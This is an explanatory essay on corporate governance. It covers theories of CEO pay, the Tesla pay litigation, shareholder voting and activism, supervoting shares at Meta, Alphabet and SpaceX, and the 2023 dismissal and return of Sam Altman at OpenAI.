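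The long rise in chief executive pay is the hardest fact to explain by managerial power. Boards became far more independent between 1950 and 2005, and quicker to dismiss chief executives, yet pay grew fastest late in that period. Greater independence should have reduced pay, unless chief executives demanded compensation for less secure jobs, as Hermalin argues. Gabaix and Landier also point out that if board capture explained the whole increase since 1980, the average chief executive would be stealing about 80 percent of their pay, which seems too much.

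The market account, in which competition for talent sets pay, doesn't explain why a large shareholder on the board reduces pay for luck, why directors with social ties to the chief executive pay more, or why companies would falsify the date of a grant. It also fits some periods and countries better than others. Gabaix and Landier concede that their model needs changes to apply before 1970. In Japan, company values rose enormously in the 1980s without a similar rise in pay, perhaps because Japanese companies promote from within and so don't bid against one another for executives.

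The two accounts conflict less than the dispute suggests. Gabaix and Landier describe average pay and say that managerial power is probably more relevant to the extremes. In their model, if a small fraction of companies overpay because of bad governance, well-governed companies have to match them, and everyone's pay can rise by a large amount. A vigilant board might then pay the going rate without knowing that captured boards had helped to set it. The general level of pay is therefore poor evidence about any particular board. How the board arrived at its figure is better evidence, but outsiders rarely see that process.

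### Tesla

A lawsuit made one such negotiation public. In 2018 Tesla's board granted Elon Musk options in twelve blocks, each for 1 percent of the company's shares. He would earn a block each time Tesla's market value rose by $50 billion and the company met a revenue or profit target. The award could be worth $55.8 billion, about 250 times the median package at comparable companies and 33 times Musk's previous package, the closest comparison. Shareholders other than Musk and his brother cast 73 percent of their votes in favor, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Court Applies Traditional Entire Fairness Standard to Large Equity Award* (2024).

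Richard Tornetta, a shareholder, sued. Delaware courts normally leave pay to the board under the business judgment rule, but they are much stricter when a company makes a deal with a shareholder who controls it. The defendants must then prove that both the process and the price were fair. Musk owned 21.9 percent, far short of a majority, so the main question was whether he controlled Tesla in some other way.

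The trial judge in *Tornetta v. Musk*, McCormick (2024), decided that Musk controlled Tesla, at least for this pay award. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the pay committee, had known Musk for 15 years. Antonio Gracias, a committee member who helped handle the award, had done business with Musk for over 20 years and regularly took holidays with Musk's family. Tesla's general counsel, who carried messages between Musk and the committee, had been Musk's divorce lawyer.

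McCormick found that Musk and the committee did not really negotiate. Ehrenpreis testified, "We were not on different sides of things." Musk proposed the plan's size and structure, and the committee worked from his proposal until he lowered it himself six months later. He changed the timetable or the terms shortly before six of the ten meetings at which directors discussed the plan. The committee also avoided the usual comparison with other companies' pay.

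The directors' main defense was that Musk would get about 6 percent more of Tesla only if he added $600 billion to its value. McCormick saw the appeal of this argument but thought it ignored the shares Musk already had. With 21.9 percent of Tesla, he would gain more than $10 billion from every $50 billion increase in its value even without the award, and he had said he didn't intend to leave. The board never asked whether it needed to pay him more to keep him. It also didn't ask him to give Tesla a set amount of his time, although he was also running SpaceX. McCormick cancelled the award. She ruled that the shareholders' vote wasn't enough to uphold it, because Tesla had wrongly described key directors as independent and had left out how the plan came about.

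Tesla's board asked shareholders to vote on the award again. Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point* reports that the board sent shareholders a copy of McCormick's opinion, and that a majority of the disinterested shares supported the award in June 2024. McCormick refused to change her ruling. According to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's Tesla Compensation*, she held that a vote after the trial couldn't cure the original conflict and that the new information given to shareholders was also misleading.

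On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's award. *Current Month (December 2025)* (O'Connell, 2025) quotes the justices as having "varying views on the liability determination" but agreeing that McCormick had chosen the wrong remedy. The court therefore neither endorsed nor overturned the finding that Musk had controlled the process. A court can cancel a deal only if it can put both sides back where they started, and Katten's article, reprinted on Mondaq, explains that Musk would have gone unpaid for work he had already done. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission* (Bell, Kristy and Grasso) reports that the court awarded $1 in damages to the shareholder who had sued.

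By then Tesla had moved its legal home to Texas. In November 2025 its shareholders approved a new, larger award worth up to $1 trillion, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinstates Elon Musk's 2018 Tesla Incentive Package*. The terms prevented Musk from collecting twice if the courts restored the 2018 options.

McCormick's findings on the process directly and strongly support Bebchuk and Fried. No rival employer was bidding, and the directors didn't consult the market prices on which the other account depends. The votes fit Bebchuk and Fried's theory less well. It holds that outrage restrains pay, yet in 2024 shareholders who had been given the judge's criticisms approved the largest award on record. They may have felt that they had received what they were promised, since Tesla's value had passed $1 trillion by the end of 2021. They may also have feared losing Musk's attention.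 Either way, one company with a famous founder is weak evidence about ordinary boards.

### Bolder decisions

Except in cases like Tesla's, even an overpaid chief executive costs a large company little relative to its earnings. Gabaix and Landier put the pay of chief executives at the 500 largest companies at about 0.5 percent of earnings between 1992 and 2003. A single bad acquisition can cost far more, so any effect of dominance on company decisions matters more than its effect on pay.

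Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira reasoned in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005) that a chief executive who needs other people's agreement has to compromise, while a powerful one can act on his or her own judgment, right or wrong. Suppose that five executives each make an independent estimate of how much to invest, and the company uses the average. Their errors partly cancel out, so the average is typically off by less than half as much as one person's estimate. If one of the five decides alone, the company will make larger errors in both directions, even though that person is no less able than the others.

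"Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance" (2005) counted a chief executive as powerful if he or she was a founder, was the only insider on the board, or held the other top titles as well. Share returns varied more at companies with powerful chief executives, who ran both the best performers and the worst. A comparison of averages would miss this, which may be one more reason researchers have found so little connection between boards and profits. It is less certain that powerful chief executives cause the variation, because founders tend to run young companies in unsettled industries, where results would vary widely under anyone. Still, the finding suggests that the success of a few dominant chief executives is weak evidence for giving others the same freedom, since chief executives with similar power also ran the worst performers.

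### Colleagues who won't object

Fraud is the clearest example of a decision that a vigilant board should stop. To falsify accounts, a chief executive usually needs finance staff to cooperate and directors not to ask questions. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (2015), by Vikramaditya Khanna, E. Han Kim and Yao Lu, found that fraud was more likely at companies where more of the top executives and directors were appointed during the chief executive's tenure. These companies were also less likely to be caught, and less likely to dismiss the chief executive if they were.

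Ties from earlier jobs, universities or clubs had no significant effect on fraud, although other researchers have linked such ties to higher pay. Gratitude for a job, or fear of losing it, may do more than friendship to make people go along with fraud. The result extends the research on co-opted directors to misconduct and to the chief executive's subordinates. Its main weakness is that researchers can observe only the fraud that someone discovers. They have to estimate the rest, and they know least about the companies that hide it best.

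Directors who fail to notice problems pay surprisingly little for it. Adams and colleagues report that insurance covered most of the $168 million payment from Enron's directors to investors after the company collapsed, and the directors personally paid only $13 million.

### Who bears the bad outcomes?

Shareholders may not mind if a powerful chief executive makes results more extreme. Someone who owns a small part of a hundred companies cares mainly about the average, because gains at some offset losses at others. Chief executives are often more cautious than such shareholders would like, since their wealth and reputation depend on one company. This is one argument for paying them in options, whose value rises with the share price but can't fall below zero.

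An invented example shows why people outside the company may see it differently. A hundred companies are each worth $100 million. Each can take a gamble with a 90 percent chance of raising its value to $120 million and a 10 percent chance of bankrupting it, leaving it worthless and causing $500 million of damage to other people that it can't pay for. If they all gamble and the outcomes are independent, about ninety will succeed and ten will fail. An investor who owned all hundred would see their total value rise from $10 billion to $10.8 billion, while other people would lose $5 billion.

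Limited liability causes the difference. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so they don't count any damage beyond that. The people harmed can't spread their risk as an investor does. A family living beside one of the ten failed plants, for example, gets no share of the other ninety companies' gains.

Diversified shareholders have some reason to care about harm to outsiders, because a fund that owns the whole market also owns many of the companies that a disaster would damage. It also has more reason to worry about a mistake that could hit every company at once, because diversification gives little protection against it. But a fund bears only the part of the harm that lowers share prices. Unless a court or regulator makes the company pay for injuries, pollution and deaths, its share price falls by much less than the full harm.

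## Can shareholders check a chief executive when the board does not?

Shareholders can't dismiss a chief executive, but they elect the directors who can. If they think the board is protecting a chief executive it should remove, they can vote against its members, back rival candidates, support an activist's campaign, sell their shares to a hostile bidder or sue. Shareholders at most large companies seldom remove anyone directly in these ways, but directors do respond to the threat. Where a founder holds most of the votes, other shareholders can do little except sue.

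### Voting against a director

Most board elections have one candidate for each seat. Under plurality voting, the traditional American rule, an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote, and shareholders who object can only withhold their votes. Many large companies now require a majority, but a director who falls short usually only has to offer to resign, and the board can refuse the offer.

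Directors can lose a shareholder vote and keep their seats. *The Power of Shareholder Votes* (Aggarwal, Dahiya and Prabhala, 2016) describes three directors of Cablevision, a media company controlled by the Dolan family, who lost elections in 2010 and 2012 but stayed on the board. At Hewlett-Packard, every director won a majority, but two resigned and a third gave up the chair.

To find out which case was more typical, Aggarwal and colleagues examined 59,568 elections of outside directors at companies in the Russell 3000 index between 2003 and 2010. Shareholders withheld about 6 percent of the votes on average. They withheld 30 percent or more in only 2,041 elections, and half or more in only 218. Among directors who had less than 30 percent of their votes withheld, 1.93 percent left the board by the end of the company's financial year, compared with 3.11 percent of those who had 30 percent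 or more withheld. Directors who kept their seats after a poor vote were more likely to lose their places on important committees and held fewer board seats at other companies afterwards.

Dissent hurts directors, but about 97 percent of those who met heavy opposition were still on the board at the end of the year. The effect wasn't significant at companies with staggered boards, where usually only a third of the directors face election each year.

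The best evidence that shareholder votes affect the chief executive comes from research by Vyacheslav Fos, Kai Li and Margarita Tsoutsoura, which Fos summarizes in *Do Director Elections Matter?* For each director, they averaged the years until the next election across all the boards on which the director sat. When directors faced election sooner, the chance that the chief executive was replaced depended more strongly on the company's performance. An average wait one standard deviation shorter made that link 15 percent stronger. The result was similar when they counted only the directors' elections at other companies, whose timing has no obvious connection to the chief executive's performance at this one.

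Directors seem to have a selfish reason to replace a failing chief executive. Those whose companies changed chief executive were more likely to keep their seats, on that board and others, than similar directors whose companies didn't. This appears to contradict Westphal's survey, in which directors who monitored closely received fewer recommendations for other boards. Perhaps investors notice when a board replaces a failing chief executive, but only the people in a board meeting see a director ask awkward questions.

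The effect of elections disappeared where the chief executive also chaired the board and so already had the most influence over the directors.

Boards also respond to some voters more than others. Heath, Huang and Shu (2025), in *All Shareholder Votes Are Not Created Equal*, studied mutual funds' votes in uncontested elections from 2007 to 2020. When an active fund, whose managers choose which shares to own, voted against a director, the director's chance of still being on the board three years later was 2.6 percentage points lower. When the vote came from a passive fund, which has to hold whatever is in its index, the chance was 1.1 points lower. The difference was larger where a fund could sell its shares easily and where executives' pay depended more on the share price. Funds that seemed better informed had no more influence than others, which suggests that boards respond to the threat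 of a sale rather than to the fund's knowledge.

Heath and colleagues also found that entrenched boards responded less to both kinds of fund. They found that funds run by the three largest index managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, had no more influence than other companies' active funds, despite owning far more shares. As savers move their money into index funds, the same percentage of votes against a director will probably put less pressure on the board.

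### Running rival candidates

When American courts decline to second-guess a board, they often point to shareholders' power to elect rival directors. In *The Myth of the Shareholder Franchise*, Bebchuk (2007) counted how often shareholders used this power. He started with 303 cases between 1996 and 2005 in which someone asked shareholders for their proxies against the company's wishes. He then removed disputes that didn't involve electing directors, as well as contests over selling the company or restructuring investment funds.

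That left 118 contests in ten years in which a rival team wanted to run the company differently. Only 24 were at companies worth more than $200 million, and the challengers won eight of those. Directors of large companies faced almost no risk of losing office this way.

Bebchuk doubts that shareholder satisfaction explains the small number of contests, because hundreds of companies had to correct their published earnings in those years and there is always a worst-performing tenth of companies. He thinks the main obstacle is that a challenger pays for a campaign whose benefits go mostly to other people. In his example, a shareholder with 3 percent of a $200 million company considers spending $500,000 on a contest with an even chance of success. After the company's own campaign costs, the contest would raise the company's value by $5 million on average, and the challenger's share of that would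 be $150,000. The challenger can recover its costs only if it wins, so its expected cost is $250,000. Because this is more than its expected gain, it stays out, even though shareholders as a group would benefit from the contest.

The sitting directors spend the company's money whether they win or lose. A rival team may also be unable to name its proposed chief executive, because good candidates with jobs elsewhere don't want to be named in a campaign that might fail.

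Bebchuk's count is strong evidence that contests were rare, but it is weaker evidence that shareholders had no power, because Fos and Aggarwal and their colleagues found that directors changed their behavior or left even when no one ran against them. The effects they found are modest, though, and shareholder pressure can't replace a determined board.

### What changed with the universal proxy card

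Before September 2022, a shareholder voting by proxy in a contested election generally had to use either the company's card or the challenger's, and couldn't choose candidates from both. American rules now require a universal proxy card that lists both sides' candidates. Sidley's *How Three Years of the Universal Proxy Card Rules Have Changed Proxy* (2025) compares contests at Russell 3000 companies before and after the change.

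| Outcome of contested votes | January 2018 to August 2022 (31 votes) | September 2022 to August 2025 (25 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Activist won at least one seat | 39% | 48% |
| Activist won exactly one seat | 10% | 24% |
| Activist won every seat it sought | 29% | None, except at Masimo |
| Average number of seats won | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Shareholders can now replace the weakest director and keep the rest, so activists win a seat more often but hardly ever win control. Activists won at least one seat in only 12 contests in each period, so a few different results would have erased the rise from 39 to 48 percent. The steep drop in sweeping victories is harder to attribute to chance. The exception is Masimo, a medical device maker whose shareholders voted its founder and chief executive, Joe Kiani, off the board in 2024. He then resigned as chief executive. Sidley, a law firm, advises that boards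 now risk less by holding a vote, which suits its clients facing activists.

According to *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Saffari, 2026), only six of the 98 activist campaigns that ended in 2026 went to a shareholder vote. Activists gained 58 board seats, 57 of them by settlement. Governance Intelligence reports a separate count by the data company Diligent, in which 84 of 85 seats came from settlements.

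Shareholders can use a settlement with the company to influence who becomes chief executive. At Fortune Brands, the investor Garden Investments privately nominated directors and demanded a new plan for choosing the next chief executive. Soon afterwards, the company backed away from a candidate it had already announced and put a Garden employee on its board, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026).

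*2025 Review of Shareholder Activism* (Rossman, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) counted a record 255 campaigns worldwide in 2025, and 32 American chief executives who resigned within a year of one. Barclays' *2024 Review of Shareholder Activism* (2025) found that 20 percent of targets over the previous two years had lost their chief executive within a year, against an average turnover of 12 percent. The 8-point difference probably overstates the effect of activism, because activists pick companies that are doing badly, where the chief executive was already at risk of losing the job. Still, it is large next to the usual rate of forced departures, about 2 or 3 percent a year, and activism is probably the most effective tool shareholders have at an ordinary company.

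### Takeovers and lawsuits

A hostile bidder tries to buy the company against the board's wishes, and if it succeeds, it can replace the directors and the chief executive. Most boards can block this with a poison pill, which lets all the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once someone acquires more than a set stake. The bidder then has to get its own candidates elected to the board so that they can cancel the pill. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, tried this at its rival Willamette in 2001. If the board is staggered, meaning only some directors are up for election each year, the bidder usually has to win two elections at least a year apart.

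Bebchuk found 88 contests over a takeover or sale in the ten years he studied, fewer than nine a year. The possibility of a bid may worry many more chief executives, but bidders mainly look for companies worth more than their share price. Activists look for much the same thing, so a chief executive who takes dangerous risks or misleads the board while the share price is rising has little to fear from either.

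Lawsuits don't depend on the share price, but courts are reluctant to judge directors' decisions. In a 2005 case about Disney's board, the judge said that redress for directors' failures had to come from shareholders' actions, not from the court. If Bebchuk is right, shareholders rarely had a practical way to act.

Pension funds took Meta's directors to trial in July 2025. They accused the board of ignoring a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission to protect users' data, over which Meta had paid a $5 billion fine. The two sides settled on the second day, before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, was due to testify. According to the Greek magazine LiFO's *Έκλεισε εξωδικαστικά η υπόθεση για τις ευθύνες της Meta*, a person who knew about the talks expected the directors' liability insurance to cover the cost. Shareholders may recover money in such a case, but the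 people responsible keep their jobs and may pay nothing themselves.

### How supervoting shares work

Suppose that a company has a billion shares. The founder owns 140 million Class B shares with ten votes each, and everyone else owns 860 million Class A shares with one vote each. If e is the founder's fraction of all the shares and k is the number of votes on each founder's share, then:

founder's share of the votes = k·e ÷ (k·e + 1 − e)

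If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder who owns 14 percent of the company has 62 percent of the votes. Owning more than one-eleventh of the company (about 9.1 percent) is enough for a majority.

Founders' shares with extra votes normally turn into ordinary shares when sold, so a founder who sells them for cash gradually gives up control. The company can prevent this by giving every shareholder one new nonvoting share for each share they own. The founder can then sell the nonvoting shares and keep the voting ones.

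| Situation | Founder's share of the company | Founder's votes | Founder's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 14% | 1,400 million of 2,260 million | 62% |
| After selling half of the Class B shares | 7% | 700 million of 1,630 million | 43% |
| After selling only the new nonvoting shares | 7% | 1,400 million of 2,260 million | 62% |

A founder with 62 percent of the votes can re-elect a director even if all the other shareholders object. Rival candidates can't win without the founder's support, so an activist has little leverage over the board, and a bidder can't get control unless the founder agrees to sell. The other shareholders can still sell their shares, which matters if the company needs to raise money from investors.

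### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Zuckerberg has about 61 percent of Meta's votes, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*. By the formula above, he would need to own roughly 13 or 14 percent of the company to have that many votes. His majority lets him choose the whole board. The directors can legally dismiss him as chief executive, but he could replace them at the next election.

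Alphabet, Google's parent company, has Class A shares with one vote each, Class B shares with ten and Class C shares with none. According to its recent annual reports, the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held a little over half of the votes, mostly through Class B shares, so they can decide together who sits on the board. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder, and the board can dismiss him.

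Elon Musk has more protection at SpaceX, which merged with his AI company, xAI, before filing for a stock market listing in 2026. Under the terms in SpaceX's amended filing, the *S-1/A*, each Class B share has ten votes, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board by themselves. Before the sale of new shares, Musk held 12.3 percent of Class A and 93.6 percent of Class B, which gave him 85.1 percent of the votes (investingLive, 2026). Pension funds that objected to the plan put his stake at 42 percent of the equity and 79 percent of the votes.

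The difference between those figures hardly matters, because Musk's control of the board depends on his share of the Class B stock, not his share of all the votes. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII 2026) pointed out in a letter to SpaceX that the Class B holders would elect and remove 51 percent of the directors for as long as a single Class B share existed. Zuckerberg would lose his majority at Meta if he sold enough of his voting shares, but Musk could sell most of his stake and still choose most of SpaceX's board, provided that he kept a majority of the remaining Class B shares.

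Another provision of the filing, which Wang and Binnie reported for Reuters, lets only the Class B holders vote Musk out as a director, chief executive or chairman. The pension funds said he can be fired only if he votes against himself, according to Fortune (2026). Governance experts cited in Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk* thought this went further than usual, since boards normally keep the formal power to remove a chief executive even where a founder has most of the votes. A board with that power can act between elections and make the founder overrule it in public, which SpaceX's directors can't do.

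### The suit against Meta's new shares

In October 2026 Meta's board approved issuing one new nonvoting Class C share for every existing share, the maneuver in the last row of the table. Zuckerberg could then sell up to half of his stake over time and keep his votes. Meta said it needed flexibility to raise money for AI, which it forecast internally could cost hundreds of billions of dollars over several years.

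Union pension funds and other shareholders sued Zuckerberg and the directors in Delaware on October 27, as Rutz (2026), in *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*, reported. They complained, among other things, that the board hadn't asked the independent shareholders to approve the plan. According to *Meta-Aktie* (2026), Meta's board itself disclosed that Zuckerberg had threatened to leave California, where voters were considering a tax on billionaires, in order to get his way. (They rejected the tax in November.)

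By late November there were ten lawsuits, and Meta had promised not to issue the Class C shares until after a trial in April 2027. CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* reports that the pause also delays a planned $60 billion share sale. In 2017 the company dropped a similar plan shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify. Lawsuits have therefore checked attempts to extend his control, though they haven't reduced the control he already has.

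Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) predicts that Meta will do better in court than Cloudflare, an internet company whose founders faced a suit over a similar plan, because Zuckerberg's majority is already in the company's charter. That's reasonable, but it doesn't account for what he would gain from the new plan, which would let him sell half of his stake and still keep his majority. He can't do that under the present charter.

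Meta's case will also test a law that Delaware passed in March 2025. Previously, a company making a deal with its controlling shareholder could avoid the strict fairness test only if both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders approved. Now either is enough, except when the controller is buying out everyone else. The law also narrowed the definition of a controlling shareholder. Someone who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect most of the directors now counts as one only with at least a third of the votes and power over how the company is managed. Musk's 21.9 percent of Tesla, which the trial judge treated as control in the dispute over his pay, would have been too little.

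A committee's approval can now be enough where shareholders' consent was also required, so more depends on whether its members are independent. The 2025 law presumes that they are if the board has found that they meet the stock exchange's standards, and a nomination by the controlling shareholder doesn't by itself count against them. The research on social ties and co-opted directors gives little support for that presumption, and a controlling founder who is also chief executive can elect every member of the committee.

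SpaceX has been a Texas company since 2024, so its shareholders can't rely on Delaware's law at all.

### Influence over the board, or a right to choose it

Managerial hegemony theory describes a chief executive who dominates the board despite owning little of the company. The directors still have the authority to dismiss the chief executive, and a few bad years or an activist shareholder with a small stake can be enough to make them use it.

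Zuckerberg doesn't need deferential directors, because he could replace all of them even if they were well informed, outspoken and free of any tie to him. Berle and Means would have classed Meta with the companies controlled by a legal device, such as Cities Service, rather than those under management control.

Control and ownership therefore remain partly separate, because Zuckerberg controls Meta but other people own most of it. If Meta loses $100 billion in value, he bears about $14 billion of the loss and the other shareholders bear the rest. He still has far more to lose than AT&T's managers did, and his votes protect him from investors who might mistake bad luck for incompetence. Whether that makes his decisions better depends on his judgment, which nobody else at Meta can overrule.

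Supervoting shares don't always protect the chief executive. At Alphabet, they probably make Pichai easier to remove, because two shareholders who know the business well wouldn't need a proxy fight to replace a board that shielded him. Meta and SpaceX lack that check because their chief executives hold the controlling votes.

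## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. He had no controlling votes to protect him, and OpenAI's investors couldn't protect him because they had no vote in choosing directors. According to managerial hegemony theory, boards have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive but seldom have it in practice. Four of OpenAI's directors used that power, but four days later the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four gave up their seats.

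### The board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, whose returns it capped. The nonprofit's board governed both. OpenAI (2023) described advancing the mission as the board's fundamental responsibility, and the directors had no duty to maximize investors' returns. Most were independent and held no equity. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to Fortune (2024), but had no seat or vote on the board.

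The nonprofit had no shareholders who could vote the directors out, and the directors chose their own successors. There were six of them.

| Director | Other role | On November 17 | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost his job and his seat | Chief executive again, but off the board until March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI, chair of the board | Lost his seat and resigned | President again, but off the board |
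| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Voted to dismiss Altman | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Voted to dismiss Altman | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted to dismiss Altman | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Voted to dismiss Altman | Left the board |

### From dismissal to return

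The board announced its decision on a Friday, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. It gave no examples. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The directors expected Brockman to give up the chair but stay at the company. They had told him nothing beforehand, and he resigned that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

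Murati soon moved to rehire Altman, according to Fortune (2023). The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman, and the company announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. Good Morning America reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 800 employees then signed a letter calling for the directors to resign and Altman to return. Sutskever also signed it and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

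The employees could have gone to Microsoft. In his message to staff on his return, Altman thanked Microsoft's executives for having been ready to take everyone.

On November 21 the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined. Microsoft got a nonvoting observer. Altman wrote that OpenAI hadn't lost a single employee or customer. But he didn't get everything he might have wanted. He was off the new board for more than three months, D'Angelo was still on it, and the board commissioned an outside review of what had happened.

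### What the directors had against him

Helen Toner gave the fullest account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, and that he had several times misinformed them about the company's safety procedures. She also said that after she published a paper comparing OpenAI unfavorably with its rival Anthropic, he lied to other directors to get her off the board.

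The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a similar complaint from a 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. As Tasha McCauley was leaving a meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning the release.

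The New Yorker also reported that when Altman became chief executive, he privately agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary. The directors were alarmed when they learned of the pact. All three men confirmed it, but Altman denied that he had agreed to it in exchange for the job, and Brockman called it informal and "purely altruistic." Whatever the motive, Altman had promised two of his own subordinates a say in whether he stayed, which was the board's decision to make.

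Sutskever supplied much of the evidence. He collected about seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Brockman shouldn't run OpenAI, and sent them as disappearing messages because he feared Altman's reaction. In October 2025 he testified in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors weren't obviously friendly with Altman. Much of his material had come from Murati, and he hadn't checked some of it with the people it concerned.

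### Altman's side, and the review

Altman has said that he was going to accept the dismissal until other people fought it, but The New Yorker reports that he flew home to San Francisco that day and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile." He said his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. People who heard one tense call say the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, and that he answered, "I can't change my personality." He doesn't recall saying it. In March 2024 he told reporters that he had thought one former director was harming OpenAI, and that he should have handled the matter with more grace.

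For an outside review, the law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and went through more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion and had stated its reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. Bret Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024).

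The two directors who supervised the review, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. OpenAI never published a full report. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had heard the findings in an oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that claim an outright lie. Some directors told the New Yorker that doubts about the review could make another one necessary. thezvi calls the investigation "mostly fake," which this evidence doesn't fully support. The findings in the former directors' favor are more convincing than the rest, because the people who commissioned the review had no motive to invent them.

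According to the summary, a loss of trust caused the dismissal, not concern about safety or the pace of development. But the two are hard to separate, because Toner and McCauley both complained about what Altman had told them, or failed to tell them, about safety reviews. Directors who can't believe the chief executive about them can't supervise safety, even if they have no objection to any particular product.

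### Why could the board dismiss him but not replace him?

The vote is evidence against the simple claim that boards only ratify what management wants. It is also easy to explain with the research on co-opted directors. Altman became chief executive in 2019, and of the other five directors only Toner joined after that, so co-option was one in six, or 0.17. The average was 0.47 at the large companies that Coles and colleagues studied. Sutskever's testimony about waiting for a board less friendly to Altman suggests that he reasoned in much the same way.

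The four directors also learned that they agreed by talking among themselves without the chief executive, which most directors in Lorsch and MacIver's survey considered improper. They acted while OpenAI was doing extremely well commercially, which would have counted against them on the usual measure of board vigilance.

The directors had less power over what happened next. OpenAI needed its researchers, money to pay them and computing power to train its models, and all of these were likely to follow Altman. Microsoft supplied most of the computing power and had a license to use OpenAI's technology, so employees who moved there could have continued similar work. Employees also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The letter doesn't show how many of them signed out of loyalty, for the money or under pressure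 from colleagues.

In Hermalin's model, the disruption from a dismissal works in the chief executive's favor, but OpenAI's directors seem to have expected almost none. WilmerHale found that they expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

In principle, a nonprofit board could have accepted the disruption. Employees claimed in their letter that directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Only a board with no duty to investors can make that threat. But Microsoft's offer to hire the staff greatly weakened it, because they would have continued building the same technology at a company with ordinary shareholders, outside the nonprofit's control.

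Means defined control as the actual power to select the board. By that test, Altman, OpenAI's employees and Microsoft together held much of the control of OpenAI for a few days, although none of them could vote for directors. Altman's power depended on people believing that the employees would leave with him, whereas AT&T's managers relied on proxy forms to stay in power and Zuckerberg relies on his special shares.

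### Did the directors just do it badly?

The dismissal may have failed simply because four inexperienced people mishandled it, when a competent board could have carried it through. WilmerHale found that the board rushed the process, and Sutskever testified that it did so because it was inexperienced. The directors chose an interim chief executive who wanted Altman back, and they demoted Brockman without finding out whether he would stay. They never gave the staff an example of what Altman had done, and the employees' letter complained that the directors had provided no written evidence despite many requests.

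Toner has defended the secrecy by saying that if Altman had learned of the plan, he would have done everything he could to stop it. That is plausible given how he spent the following days, but it justifies silence only until the vote. After the vote, Altman knew, and the directors still said little to the 800 people whose cooperation they needed. They may have held back because publishing Sutskever's evidence would have exposed Murati as a source.

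With better preparation, the board could have had a committed successor, a published list of incidents and perhaps a private understanding with Microsoft. More of the staff would probably have hesitated, and a delay of even two weeks would have made a collective walkout harder to organize. Microsoft could still have hired everyone, and it would still have wanted a quick return to normal. Poor preparation probably explains why the directors lost so fast, but they had little room for mistakes because they depended on the staff and on one supplier of money and computing power.

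We can't tell from a single case how much each cause mattered. OpenAI is also a poor guide to what would happen at an ordinary company, because most chief executives couldn't take almost all the employees with them.

### The structure since October 2025

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, had the authority to object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity." After about a year of review and negotiation, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge and accepted a list of conditions.

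Bret Taylor (2025) announced the new structure on October 28, 2025, in *Built to benefit everyone*. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation initially held 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27 percent and employees and other investors held 47 percent. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price is over ten times higher after 15 years. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Altman took no equity. It also reports an argument that the foundation should have received more than half of the company.

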